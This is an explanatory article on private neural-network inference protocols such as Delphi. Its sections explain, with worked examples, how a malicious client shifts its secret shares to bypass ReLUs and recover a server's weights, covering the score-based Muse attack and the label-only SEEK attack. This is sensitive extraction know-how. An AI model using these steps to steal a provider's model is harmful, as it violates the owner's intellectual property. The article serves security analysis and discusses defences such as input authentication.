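# Malicious clients and servers in private neural network inference

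## How private inference divides the work between client and server

Private inference lets a client get a prediction from a server's neural network when neither wants to show the other what it has. The client's input might be a medical scan or a frame from a baby monitor. The server wants to protect the network's weights, the numbers (often millions) that training produced. When the protocol ends, the client should have the prediction and know nothing more about the weights than the prediction reveals, and the server should have learned nothing about the input.

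*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) points out that an ordinary prediction service exposes either the user's sensitive input, which is sent to the provider, or the provider's proprietary network, which is put on the user's device. The Delphi system, built at UC Berkeley, protects both by splitting every step of the computation between the two machines, as do MiniONN, Gazelle and CrypTFlow2, which date from around the same time. These systems ran image-recognition networks of modest size. Current protocols can run transformers, including language models that produce text token by token, as in *ROSETTA* (2026), but according to *SecMoE* (2026) the usual test models, BERT and GPT-2, are still much smaller than those in practical use. Delphi is still a good starting point because much of the later work on dishonest clients builds on its design.

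### The network as a chain of layers

Delphi runs networks that alternate between linear layers and ReLU layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = W·x, where W is a table of weights. (It usually adds a constant too, which doesn't matter here.) Convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling are all linear. A ReLU layer replaces each negative number in y with zero, leaves the others unchanged, and passes the result to the next linear layer. The last linear layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

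Without ReLU, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. ReLU also accounts for much of the cryptographic overhead.

The weights are secret, but the architecture usually is not. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), for instance, assumes that both parties know the number of layers and the type and size of each. A client that wants to steal the model therefore knows exactly which weights it has to recover.

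### The cryptographic tools

Delphi is a hybrid protocol that uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the ReLUs, and passes values between them as additive shares.

Homomorphic encryption allows someone without the key to compute on encrypted numbers. If E(a) is the number a encrypted under the client's key, the server can produce E(a + b) from E(a) and E(b), and E(w·a) from E(a) and a number w that it knows. A linear layer consists only of such multiplications and additions, so the server can apply its weights to an encrypted list of numbers without seeing the numbers. The weights stay on the server, unencrypted. Because the client will decrypt the result, the scheme also needs function privacy, which means that the returned ciphertext must not reveal how the server computed it.

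Running the whole network this way is difficult because the reasonably fast schemes allow only a fixed number of multiplications in a row, and a ReLU is not made of multiplications and additions. Polynomials can replace the ReLUs, but Chen and Fan (2022) judged in *SEEK* that even then these schemes could not handle networks deeper than three or four layers. The ReLUs are therefore computed with a second method.

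An additive share is one half of a number that has been split at random. All the arithmetic takes place modulo a prime p, which means that numbers wrap around at p like the hours on a clock. To split x, draw a random x_S between 0 and p − 1 for the server and give the client x_C = x − x_S, so that

x = x_C + x_S mod p.

Take p = 101 and x = 7. If the random draw gives the server 68, the client gets 40, because 40 + 68 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Someone who sees only the 40 has learned nothing about x, since each of the 101 possible values of x fits with exactly one value of the other share, and all of those are equally likely. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so −20 appears as 81. (Real protocols use a far larger p and scale the network's decimals up to whole numbers.)

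Either party can change the hidden number by changing its own share, without knowing what the number is. If the client adds 5 to its share of 40, the shares become 45 and 68, which add up to 113, and the hidden number goes from 7 to 12.

Oblivious transfer is a protocol between a sender with two strings and a receiver with one bit. The receiver gets the string that its bit selects and learns nothing about the other. The sender does not learn which string the receiver received.

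The remaining technique, garbled circuits, handles the ReLUs. Computing a ReLU requires checking whether a number is positive, which is awkward with additions and multiplications but easy with logic gates on bits. The server therefore writes the function as a circuit. For every wire it draws two random strings, called wire labels, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Then it encrypts each gate. For an AND gate, in the textbook version, it makes four ciphertexts, one for each combination of input labels. Three contain the output wire's 0-label and one contains its 1-label. The server shuffles the four and sends them to the client. A client that has one label for each of the two input wires can open exactly one ciphertext, which contains one output label. The client cannot tell which bit that label stands for or work out the other label. It uses the output label to evaluate the next gate, and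 continues to the end of the circuit.

The client first needs one label for every input wire. The server sends the labels for its own input bits directly. It must not learn the client's bits, but it also must not send both labels for a client's wire, because a client with both could run the circuit on several inputs and compare the results. They therefore use oblivious transfer, in which the server offers both labels and the client receives only the one that matches its bit, without the server learning which.

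### Delphi before the input arrives

In Delphi, at the start of each linear layer, the client holds a random list r that it drew itself, and the server holds x − r, where x is the layer's true input. These are additive shares of x. The client and server then convert their shares of the layer's input into shares of its output, so that the next layer can begin in the same way.

Most of the heavy cryptography happens in a preprocessing phase, before the client has an input. This phase depends only on the network's architecture and weights.

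For each linear layer, the client draws its mask r, encrypts it and sends E(r). The server draws a random list s, uses its weights W to compute E(W·r − s), and returns the result. The client decrypts it and now holds r and W·r − s, while the server holds s. Even though the client knows r, it learns nothing about W, because the random list s completely hides the product W·r.

The server then garbles a circuit for the ReLU that follows. The circuit takes three inputs: the client's share of y, W·r − s; the server's share of y, which does not exist yet; and r′, the mask that the client has drawn for the next layer. It adds the two shares to get y, applies the ReLU and subtracts r′. The server sends the garbled circuit to the client, which gets the labels for the bits of W·r − s and r′ through oblivious transfer. Both values are already fixed, so the transfer can be done in advance.

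According to *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* (2022), at the end of this phase the client stores its random lists, the garbled circuits and the labels for its own inputs. The server stores its random lists and the information it needs to encode a circuit's inputs and decode its outputs.

### Delphi once the input arrives

The online phase starts when the client has its input x. It sends x − r, which to the server is a list of random-looking numbers. The server computes W·(x − r) + s with ordinary arithmetic, no encryption involved, and can use a graphics processor for it. The two parties now hold shares of the layer's output, because the masks cancel:

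(W·r − s) + (W·(x − r) + s) = W·x = y.

For the ReLU, the server sends the labels that stand for its share of y. The client already has the other labels, so it can evaluate the circuit, which computes ReLU(y) − r′. The client can't read this result, because it knows r′ and could add it to recover ReLU(y), the true value inside the network. Instead, the circuit's output is masked, which *AESPA* (2022) marks as a one-time pad in its table of Delphi's steps, and the client sends it to the server to decode. The client now holds r′ and the server holds the next layer's input minus r′, so the input is split between them as it was at the start of this layer.

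In this example, a layer has a single weight of 3, and p is again 101. The input is 7, so the true output is 21.

| Step | Client has | Server has | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing masks | r = 40, r′ = 90 | W = 3, s = 15 | Client sends E(40) |
| Linear layer, preprocessing | W·r − s = 105 = 4 | s = 15 | Server sends E(4) |
| ReLU, preprocessing | Garbled circuit, labels for 4 and 90 | Both labels for every wire | Server sends the circuit; labels go by oblivious transfer |
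| Input arrives | x = 7 | x − r = 68 | Client sends 68 |
| Linear layer, online | 4 | 3·68 + 15 = 219 = 17 | Nothing |
| ReLU, online | r′ = 90 | 21 − 90 = 32 | Server sends labels for 17; client returns the masked 32 |

The shares after the linear layer are 4 and 17, which add up to 21. After the ReLU they are 90 and 32, which also add up to 21 modulo 101. If the linear layer's output had been negative, the server would have held 0 − 90 = 11 (modulo 101) instead of 32. The server cannot tell which case occurred.

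This continues until the last linear layer, which has no ReLU after it. The server then sends its share of that layer's output to the client, which adds its own share to get the list of scores.

Gazelle used the same combination of tools but did the encrypted multiplication while the client was waiting. Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, in their *DELPHI* talk, put its cost for one prediction by ResNet-32, an image classifier, at about 600 megabytes of traffic and 82 seconds. Moving the encryption into preprocessing brought this down to about 350 megabytes and 13 seconds. (The paper's headline figure, a 22-fold improvement in latency, also depends on replacing some of the ReLUs with quadratic functions, which are cheaper to compute on shares.)

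The parties still have to repeat the preprocessing for every prediction. If a client used the same r for two inputs, it would send x − r and then x′ − r, and the server could subtract one from the other to get x − x′. The circuits also take up storage. *CryptoNite* (2021), a study of the resources such systems use from end to end, found that the client needs the most storage, with 5.3 gigabytes for garbled circuits.

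### Secure compared with what?

The claim that the client learns nothing else is hard to state in a provable form, because the client may already know things about the model, and the prediction it is supposed to learn depends on the weights. Cryptographers address this with a comparison, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) describes for two-party computation in general.

In the ideal arrangement, the client gives its input x and the server gives its weights to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt. The trusted party computes the prediction, returns it to the client, and gives the server nothing. A protocol counts as secure if an attacker who takes part in it can do no more harm than an attacker who deals with the trusted party.

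Even the trusted party gives the client the prediction, which contains some information about the weights. A client that sends enough well-chosen queries can learn a good deal about the model without cheating, and a protocol that matches the ideal perfectly does not prevent this. Each prediction reveals more if the server has agreed to return a full list of scores rather than just the name of the winning class.

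The definitions differ in what they allow the attacker to do.

Semi-honest security assumes that each party follows the protocol exactly but may study everything it saw: its own input, its own random numbers and every message it received. To prove a protocol secure in this sense, one describes a simulator, an algorithm that takes only the party's own input and output and produces a fake record of the run that no efficient test can tell from a real one. Since the simulator works without the other party's secret, the real record cannot contain anything useful about that secret beyond what the party's own input and output reveal.

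To fake the view of Delphi's server, the simulator replaces E(r) with encryptions of zeros and x − r with random numbers. To fake the client's view, it replaces W·r − s with random numbers, uses simulated garbled circuits, and picks the server's final share so that the shares add up to the right prediction.

Malicious security drops the assumption that parties follow the protocol, so a party may send any messages it likes. The ideal arrangement is adjusted to allow what no two-party protocol can prevent. A dishonest party can give the trusted party a different input from the one it was supposed to use, refuse to take part, or stop the run before the other side has its result. A server could therefore supply weights other than the ones it advertises, or leave the client with no prediction, without violating malicious security.

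Within those bounds, the definition requires that for every attack on the real protocol, there is an attack on the ideal arrangement with indistinguishable results. "Results" here means the attacker's output together with the honest party's output, so the definition covers correctness as well as secrecy. If the client gets a prediction at all, it is what the model the server supplied computes on the client's input.

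Client-malicious security lies between semi-honest and fully malicious security. The client may deviate from the protocol in any way, while the server follows it but may still try to learn the client's input from what it sees. Xu and colleagues credit this model to *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) and repeat its argument that a company with a reputation to protect runs the server, while the clients may number in the thousands and could be anyone.

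### What a semi-honest proof leaves open

Lindell notes that semi-honest security rules out accidental leaks and can be enough for parties who basically trust each other and only want to be sure that no record of their data ends up elsewhere. It also has much less overhead than malicious security. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, attribute its popularity to the overhead of two-party computation and still count the vast majority of private inference protocols as semi-honest.

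But the proof applies only when all parties follow the protocol. Lindell calls this a very weak model of an attacker. In some natural protocols, a party can break security completely just by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way. Other deviations may be harmless, depending on what the particular semi-honest protocol checks.

Delphi checks very little. In the example, the client decrypts the number 4 during preprocessing and should then collect the labels for 4 through oblivious transfer. It can ask for the labels for 9 instead, and the server cannot tell, because oblivious transfer hides the receiver's choice. When the circuit runs, it adds 9 and 17, and the network continues with 26 instead of 21. The client still doesn't know either number, but it has changed the hidden value by an amount it chose. Chen and Fan point out that in hybrid protocols of this type, a client can do the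 same to the input and output of every non-linear layer.

A dishonest server can also attack, for instance by corrupting part of a garbled circuit and watching whether the client aborts. The client's attack is more direct, since it can recover the weights by making enough of these shifts and using the scores it gets back.

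## Recovering weights when the server returns scores

ReLU is what makes a network's weights hard to work out from its answers, since everything else in the network is linear. In the *Muse* paper, Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a client can take the ReLUs out of the computation by changing its own shares. It can then find the weights by solving linear equations, with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack of the time. (In a black-box attack, the client follows the protocol, chooses inputs and studies the outputs.)

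A client can't carry out this attack on an ordinary prediction service, because it only sends an input and gets an answer. The shares make the attack possible. In their talk on Muse, Lehmkuhl and colleagues list Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN, CrypTFlow2, SecureML and EzPC as vulnerable to it.

### Taking out a ReLU

Let y be the hidden number that enters a ReLU, and let d be a number large enough to make y + d positive. The client adds d to its share before the ReLU and subtracts d from its share afterwards. The next layer then receives

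ReLU(y + d) − d = (y + d) − d = y.

In an honest run, a negative y would have become 0, but now it gets through unchanged. The client doesn't need to know y. It only has to choose a d that outweighs any negative value the layer is likely to produce, without pushing y + d past p/2, where the protocol would treat it as negative.

In Delphi, the client can make both changes during preprocessing, when it collects its labels by oblivious transfer. It requests the labels for (W·r − s) + d instead of W·r − s, and for r′ + d instead of r′. The circuit subtracts r′ + d from the ReLU's result, so the server gets ReLU(y + d) − r′ − d. The client keeps r′ as its share, and the two shares add up to y.

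The one-weight network from the previous section's worked example illustrates this. The weight is still 3, p is 101, and the masks are r = 40, r′ = 90 and s = 15, but the input is now −5, so y is −15. The client's share of y is 4, as before, and the server's is 82, which add up to 86, or −15 modulo 101. With d = 30, the client asks for the labels for 34 and for 90 + 30 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101. The circuit adds 34 and 82 to get 15 modulo 101. Because 15 is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the circuit then subtracts 19 to get −4, or 97 modulo 101. The client's 90 and the server's 97 again add up to 86, so −15 has passed through the ReLU unchanged. In an honest run, the server would have held 11, and the shares would have added up to 0.

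### Why the server sees nothing unusual

The server has received 97 instead of 11, but it cannot tell that anything is wrong, because the random r′ masks either number and oblivious transfer hides which labels the client took. The final scores might look strange, but only the client sees them.

Some other hybrid protocols have the client decrypt its share of a layer's output, run the ReLU with the server, and then encrypt its new share for the next layer. The client can change its share after decrypting it and change the new one before encrypting it. Chen and Fan note that the server can't detect this because the encryption is secure. In both designs, the techniques that keep the client's input private also prevent the server from detecting cheating.

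### Six weights in six queries

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score. Its layers add no constants, and its weights are

W1 = [[2, −1], [−3, 1]] and W2 = [1, 2].

On the input x = (1, 1), the first layer produces (1, −2). The ReLUs turn this into (1, 0), and the score is 1·1 + 2·0 = 1. If the client adds 10 to both hidden values before the ReLUs, the ReLUs receive 11 and 8 and output them unchanged. The client then subtracts 10 from each, so the second layer receives (1, −2). The score is now 1·1 + 2·(−2) = −3, which is W2·W1·x.

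Removing both ReLUs doesn't by itself give the client the weights. However many inputs it tried, the client would learn only the product W2·W1 = [−4, 1], and many different choices of W1 and W2 have that product. The client has to examine the network one piece at a time, and it has two more tricks for this. It can apply a large negative shift before a ReLU to set the hidden unit to zero whatever the input was, since ReLU(y − 10) = 0 as long as y is below 10. It can then add any number it likes after the ReLU. Chen and Fan point out that together these tricks give a client accurate control over the outputs of a ReLU layer.

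In the table below, "0" means the client has forced a hidden unit to zero, "1" means it has forced the unit to zero and then added 1, and "open" means it has added 10 before the ReLU and subtracted 10 afterward, so that the ReLU has no effect.

| Query | Input | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Score | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 0 | 1 | First weight of W2 is 1 |
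| 2 | any | 0 | 1 | 2 | Second weight of W2 is 2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | open | 0 | 2 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2, top left of W1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0 | open | −6 | −6 ÷ 2 = −3, bottom left of W1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | open | 0 | −1 | −1 ÷ 1 = −1, top right of W1 |
| 6 | (0, 1) | 0 | open | 2 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1, bottom right of W1 |

The first two queries bypass the first layer because the client overwrites all of its outputs. Each of the other four sends a single 1 into the first layer and lets one hidden value reach the score. That value is multiplied by a weight of W2, which the client already knows and can divide out.

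### Larger networks and more scores

The same procedure works on a deeper network, starting from the last linear layer and moving backwards. Suppose the client knows all the layers after layer k. It sets every input of layer k to zero except input j, which it sets to 1. Layer k then outputs column j of its weight table W_k, meaning the weights that lead out of input j. The client opens all the later ReLUs, so that the rest of the network is just one known matrix A, the product of the later weight tables. The scores are

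A · (column j of W_k).

The column is the only unknown here, so the client has a set of linear equations for the column's weights. The client doesn't need to know the layers before k, since it has replaced their output. If the layers add constants, the client first runs the query with zeros as the input to layer k, works out the constants from the scores, and subtracts their effect from later results.

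Each score provides one equation. The toy network returned a single score, so each query revealed one weight. A classifier with n_c classes returns n_c scores, so one query can reveal n_c weights. Chen and Fan therefore list the Muse attack as requiring 1/n_c queries per parameter.

A network with 784 inputs (a small greyscale image), 100 hidden units and 10 scores has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second. To get the second layer, the client sets one hidden unit at a time to 1 and the others to 0. The ten scores are the ten weights leading out of that unit, so 100 queries are enough. For the first layer, the client sends an image with a single 1 in it. This produces 100 unknown hidden values but only ten equations, so the client lets the values of ten hidden units through and forces the other 90 to zero. It solves for those ten weights, then repeats the query with the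 next ten units. This takes ten queries per pixel, or 7,840 for the layer. The whole network takes 7,940 queries for 79,400 weights, or one query for every ten weights.

This count assumes that the ten equations are independent. If they aren't, the client can try a different group of hidden units. If a later layer has fewer units than there are scores, a query can't reveal more weights than that layer has units, because everything has to pass through it.

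### The same weights, not just the same behaviour

Chen and Fan distinguish exact extraction, which recovers every parameter of the target, from functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a network with the same outputs. They say that a client of an unencrypted prediction service can at best achieve the second, because different sets of weights can give the same outputs.

In the toy network, for instance, one could double the two weights that lead into hidden unit 1 and halve the weight that leads out of it. The weights would then be

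W1 = [[4, −2], [−3, 1]] and W2 = [0.5, 2].

Hidden unit 1's output is now always twice as large as before, but its weight in the next layer is half as large, so every input gets the same score as with the original weights. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change the scores either, so a client can't tell these networks apart with any number of ordinary queries.

A client that shifts shares can tell the original network from the altered one with its first query. It sets hidden unit 1 to exactly 1, and the score is then 1 for the original network and 0.5 for the altered one. Because the client can set a particular unit to a known value, it learns both the scale and the order of the hidden units.

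In their talk, Lehmkuhl and colleagues also say that their attack extracts the weights perfectly, while the earlier attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) approximates them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports a largest error in any single weight of less than one hundred-millionth, so the gain in precision is small and matters less to an attacker than the number of queries.

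### How many queries it saves

The abstract of the Muse paper gives the reduction in queries as 22 to 312 times, and the talk gives it as 24 to 312. Both compare against the attack of Carlini and colleagues, who extracted six small, fully connected networks with one output each. With one output, shifting shares should take one query per weight, so dividing the black-box query counts by the number of weights gives an estimate of the reduction.

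| Network (units per layer) | Weights | Black-box queries | Queries saved, at one per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24× |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30× |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92× |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206× |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227× |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312× |

The results run from 24 to 312, the same range as in the talk, so these are very probably the networks used in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but 10·20 + 20·20 + 20·1 is 620. Using 420 would give a saving of 334 times, which is outside the range. It is less clear where the abstract's figure of 22 comes from. For the 784-32-1 network, that figure would mean about 27,400 queries, slightly more than one per weight.

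The well-known saving of 312 comes from a network with 210 weights. The saving on the two image-sized networks is closer to 24 or 30. However, all six networks have a single output, so none of these figures includes the further saving from getting many scores per query.

Researchers have improved black-box extraction since the 2020 baseline. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods still mostly fail on "expansive" networks, roughly those whose layers get wider.

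### How deep a network

Accounts differ on how large a network the attack has handled. In the talk, Lehmkuhl and colleagues say that they evaluated it on networks 100 times deeper than those of the black-box attack, with 60 times the parameters. Chen and Fan, comparing the same two attacks, give a maximum depth of 10 for Muse and 4 for the black-box attack, a ratio of 2.5.

A network a hundred times deeper than four layers would have 400 layers, which contradicts the figure of ten if both count depth in the same way. The paper's abstract refers only to "much deeper networks". Ten layers seems the safer figure, since it is a plain count and would be consistent with the small image classifier that the talk uses to measure Muse's speed. The claim about parameters is easier to believe, since sixty times the largest network in the table would be about 6 million weights.

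Depth shouldn't matter much in principle, but rounding may cause problems in practice. According to the talk, the work required grows with the number of parameters, not with the depth. This matches the derivation above, in which a weight in the first layer takes as much work to recover as one near the end. However, protocols usually have to scale their whole numbers back down after multiplying, which loses a little precision. A weight in an early layer affects the scores only through all the later layers, so these errors can build up. Chen and Fan present their own attack as free of the numerical error that very deep networks cause, which suggests that they saw it as a weakness of Muse's approach.

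The code that Lehmkuhl and colleagues released keeps the attack in Python scripts, separate from the Rust code that implements the protocols. They appear to have run the attack on a simulation of the shifted computation, rather than over a network against a running server. A simulation is enough to count queries, because the algebra is the same, but it is little help in estimating how long a real attack would take.

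### What the attack needs

The client must know the architecture to tell which shares belong to which hidden units. The architecture is usually public, and Fang and colleagues point out that even if it weren't, a client would learn it by taking part in the computation of each layer.

The activation function must be linear over some range, so that a shift can move the hidden value into that range. ReLU is ideal because it is linear for all positive numbers. Chen and Fan say that the shifting technique carries over almost unchanged to other functions made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It also extends to functions like swish, a smooth curve that approaches a straight line for large inputs.

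The client also needs many queries to the same model, around 50,000 for a network with half a million weights and ten scores. At Delphi's 13 seconds and 350 megabytes per prediction for ResNet-32, that would take seven and a half days and 17.5 terabytes, not counting the preprocessing. The server could slow the attack considerably by limiting how often each client may query. But it can't tell which queries are part of an attack, so it would have to limit honest clients too, and an attacker could split the queries among several accounts.

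Above all, the attack needs a server that, like Delphi's, doesn't check whether the client's numbers are consistent from one step to the next. Fang and colleagues write that verifying the client's input makes the attack infeasible. The defence that Lehmkuhl and colleagues propose does this with authentication tags.

An unchecked client could also try to change the model's output instead of recovering its weights. *RobPI* (2026) describes an attack on semi-honest protocols, called PI-Attack, in which a malicious client does this with a small number of queries. This would matter where other people rely on the result, as in fraud detection and intrusion detection, two of the paper's examples.

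Finally, the server has to return the scores, because the client can't solve the equations above with only the winning class. Returning only the class may not protect the weights, however, since Chen and Fan's attack recovers them from class labels alone, using about 46 queries per weight.

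## Recovering weights when the server returns only a class label

In Chen and Fan's label-only attack, the client shifts its shares until two classes tie. Very small changes inside the network can then change the label.

The attack is called SEEK, for "Safe-Error Extraction attack". Safe-error attacks come from hardware security, where an attacker disturbs one step of a chip's computation and checks whether the final result changes. Learning that the disturbed step didn't affect the result can be enough to reveal a secret.

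To find the highest score without revealing any of the scores, the two parties run one more non-linear step, called argmax, on their shares of the scores. This extra step gives the client another opportunity to interfere, because it can change its shares before the comparison and so add any number to any class's score.

### Finding a tie

A critical point is a set of inputs and shifts for which two classes tie for first place. To see how a client finds one, take the toy network from the score-based attack and give it a second class. The first layer is still W1 = [[2, −1], [−3, 1]], and the scores of the two classes are

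A = h1 + 2·h2 and B = 3·h1 − h2,

where h1 and h2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. On the input (1, 1), the ReLUs again turn the hidden values 1 and −2 into 1 and 0, so A scores 1 and B scores 3. The client sees only the label, B.

If the client adds 5 to A's score, the label changes from B to A. The number that produces a tie therefore lies between 0 and 5, and the client can find it by bisection, trying the midpoint each time. Adding 2.5 gives A, 1.25 gives B, 1.875 gives B, and later trials converge on 2. Twenty halvings narrow the range to a width of about 0.000005. In a large network, the client draws two random sets of shifts for one layer, redraws them until they produce different labels, and then bisects between them.

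When classes A and B are tied for the highest score, almost any change to a hidden value affects the label, while away from a tie a small change rarely does. The client can check for a tie with two queries, adding a tiny amount to A's score in the first and to B's score in the second. If the scores are tied, A should win the first query and B the second. If they have moved apart by more than the added amount, the same class wins both.

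### Reading one hidden value

Suppose the client has its tie and wants to know y, the hidden value that enters a particular ReLU. It first subtracts 1 from y and checks whether the tie still holds. If y is negative or zero, the ReLU's output stays 0 and the tie holds. If y is positive, the output drops and the tie breaks.

For a negative y, the client then adds a growing shift before the ReLU. The output remains 0 until the shift exceeds |y|. For a positive y, the client subtracts a shift before the ReLU and adds the same shift afterwards. The two cancel as long as the shift is smaller than y. Once the shift exceeds y, the ReLU outputs 0, and adding the shift back gives the shift itself instead of y.

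The table shows both cases in the toy network, with 2 added to A's score to create the tie. The check adds 0.01 to A and then to B.

| Hidden value | Shift before ReLU | Shift after ReLU | Passed on | Score A | Score B | Labels in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = −2 | +1 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | A, B (tie) |
| y = −2 | +1.9 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | A, B (tie) |
| y = −2 | +2.1 | none | 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | A, A (broken) |
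| y = 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | A, B (tie) |
| y = 1 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | A, B (tie) |
| y = 1 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | B, B (broken) |

The first tie breaks at a shift of 2, so the hidden value is −2. The second breaks at a shift of 1, so the hidden value is 1. The client locates each breaking point by bisection, as it did to find the tie.

### From hidden values to weights

Once the client can read hidden values, it can choose a layer's inputs so that each reading reveals one parameter. It does this by forcing ReLU outputs to zero and then adding its own numbers. If it sets all of a layer's inputs to zero, the layer outputs only its biases, the constants it adds to each result, and the client can read these one at a time.

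It then sets a single input to a known value x and leaves the rest at zero. Each hidden value is now y = w·x + b, so

w = (y − b) / x.

If a unit has a value of 0.5 when all inputs are zero and −5.5 when one input is 2 and the rest are zero, the weight from that input to the unit is (−5.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −3.

Every change to the layer's inputs also changes the scores, so the client needs a new tie each time. But the client can use one tie to recover all the weights that lead out of the same input, so finding ties takes little work.

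A convolution slides a small table of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image, so each weight acts at every position. Chen and Fan use this to make their readings more accurate. They set every third pixel in each direction to x and the others to zero, so that a 3-by-3 window always covers exactly one non-zero pixel. About a ninth of the hidden values then depend on the same weight and are equal. The client shifts all of these values together, which changes the scores much more than shifting one would.

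The paper also uses a larger x for layers with more inputs. For a 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input channels, its formula gives x = 12. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but wide layers tend to have small weights, and a larger x makes up for this.

### What remains unknown in the last layer

No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client can't read the layer's outputs in this way and can only compare them. When all inputs to the layer are zero, its outputs equal its biases. If class A's output needs an extra 0.7 to tie with class B's, then B's bias is 0.7 higher than A's, but the biases could be 0 and 0.7 or 5 and 5.7.

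The client can likewise recover only the differences between weights. In the toy network, it can set h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 and find that A needs an extra 2, which means B's weight from the first hidden unit is 2 higher than A's. The actual weights are 1 and 3, but 0 and 2 would fit equally well. So the client recovers the biases up to one unknown constant, and the weights up to one unknown constant for each input of the layer. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters and 512 inputs to its last layer, that leaves 513 unknown constants.

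No label-only attack can do better, because adding the same amount to every score never changes which is highest. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the label either. An honest client therefore can't learn the scale of the scores, but a client that shifts shares can, because doubling all the toy network's scores would raise the amount A needs to tie with B from 2 to 4.

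The missing constants hardly matter to someone who wants a working copy of the model, because softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the same amount is added to every score. A client with an accurate copy can therefore compute the class probabilities, even though the server never returned them.

### Why errors do not build up with depth

In SEEK, the client measures the size of its own shift when the tie breaks. The later layers affect only whether the tie breaks, and the client doesn't need to know their weights. The score-based attack, by contrast, requires the client to solve equations that contain all the later layers.

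An error in one layer therefore doesn't carry over to another. The client can also extract the layers in any order, and Chen and Fan note that this makes the work easy to distribute. Several machines or accounts could each take a few layers.

The network's depth could still matter in another way, because the client can notice a change to an early hidden value only if the change reaches the scores. Chen and Fan list the depth their attack can handle as "unlimited", but they base this on the argument above and a test on one network, ResNet-18.

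In that test, the weight errors tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, except for the last layer. Chen and Fan attribute this to shifts that raise the scores of both tied classes by nearly the same amount. Suppose h2 had a weight of 2 in both of the toy network's scores. Pushing its hidden value above zero would raise A and B equally, so the tie would remain and the client would overestimate the shift it needed. This is more likely near the output, where the path from a hidden value to the scores is simpler. The client can reduce the problem by repeating the measurement from a different tie.

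### The ResNet-18 experiment

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They needed 45.8 queries per parameter on average. Since each check of a tie takes two queries, this allows about 23 checks per parameter. The average relative error was 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for biases and 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ for weights, which means that a weight of 0.1 would typically be off by about 0.000004. (The paper's abstract gives a looser figure, an average error of less than 0.03%.)

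It isn't clear whether the experiment extracted the whole model. The paper reports averages for each layer without saying whether these cover all 11.7 million parameters or a sample, and it doesn't compare a rebuilt network with the original. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the total at about 500 million queries, but this equals the average multiplied by the number of parameters, so it doesn't show whether every parameter was extracted. A full extraction would have been feasible in a simulation, since a graphics card can run ResNet-18 thousands of times a second. Still, the experiment establishes only the number of queries and the accuracy per parameter, and the figure for a whole model is an extrapolation.

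Chen and Fan ran the test in PyTorch, an ordinary machine-learning library, and do not describe running a cryptographic protocol. Real protocols work with whole numbers, so rounding in later layers might hide a small change and make a tie appear to hold when it should have broken. But whole-number weights could help the attack, because the client could round a close estimate to the exact value.

Extraction takes far more queries when the server hides the scores. With scores, a single query to ResNet-18 could reveal up to 512 weights, one for each input of the last layer. SEEK needs 45.8 queries for one weight, about 23,000 times as many per weight. But it works on a much larger network than label-only attacks by honest clients. Ito and colleagues demonstrated those attacks on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each.

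### Max-pooling and other activations

ResNet-18 also contains a max-pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The smaller values are discarded, and because windows can overlap, one value may appear in several outputs. To read a particular value, the client adds a large negative number to all the others. The target is then the largest value in every window that contains it, and the ReLU sets the remaining outputs to zero. The client looks for a tie under these conditions and runs the usual test, applying its correction to all of the target's outputs at once.

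Some layers receive input from two places because the network's skip connections carry values past some layers and add them back in later. The client therefore forces additional ReLU layers to zero, so that only its chosen values get through.

The test on a single hidden value depends on the kink in ReLU at zero, but the function doesn't have to be flat on one side. Leaky ReLU, for example, might multiply negative numbers by 0.1. For a negative y, the client can add d before the activation and subtract 0.1·d afterwards, and these cancel until y + d passes zero. ReLU6, which also caps its output at 6, has a second kink. Swish is harder because it is smooth, so a tie would break gradually instead of at a definite point. Chen and Fan report no experiment with it. They expect the safe-error idea to work on decision trees too, where changing one intermediate value can flip a branch, but leave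 the analysis to later work.

### Shuffling the hidden values

A server might try to stop targeted shifts by shuffling the hidden values before each non-linear layer, so that the client doesn't know which share belongs to which unit. Chen and Fan write that this makes the attack harder only by a constant factor, but they give no proof or experiment.

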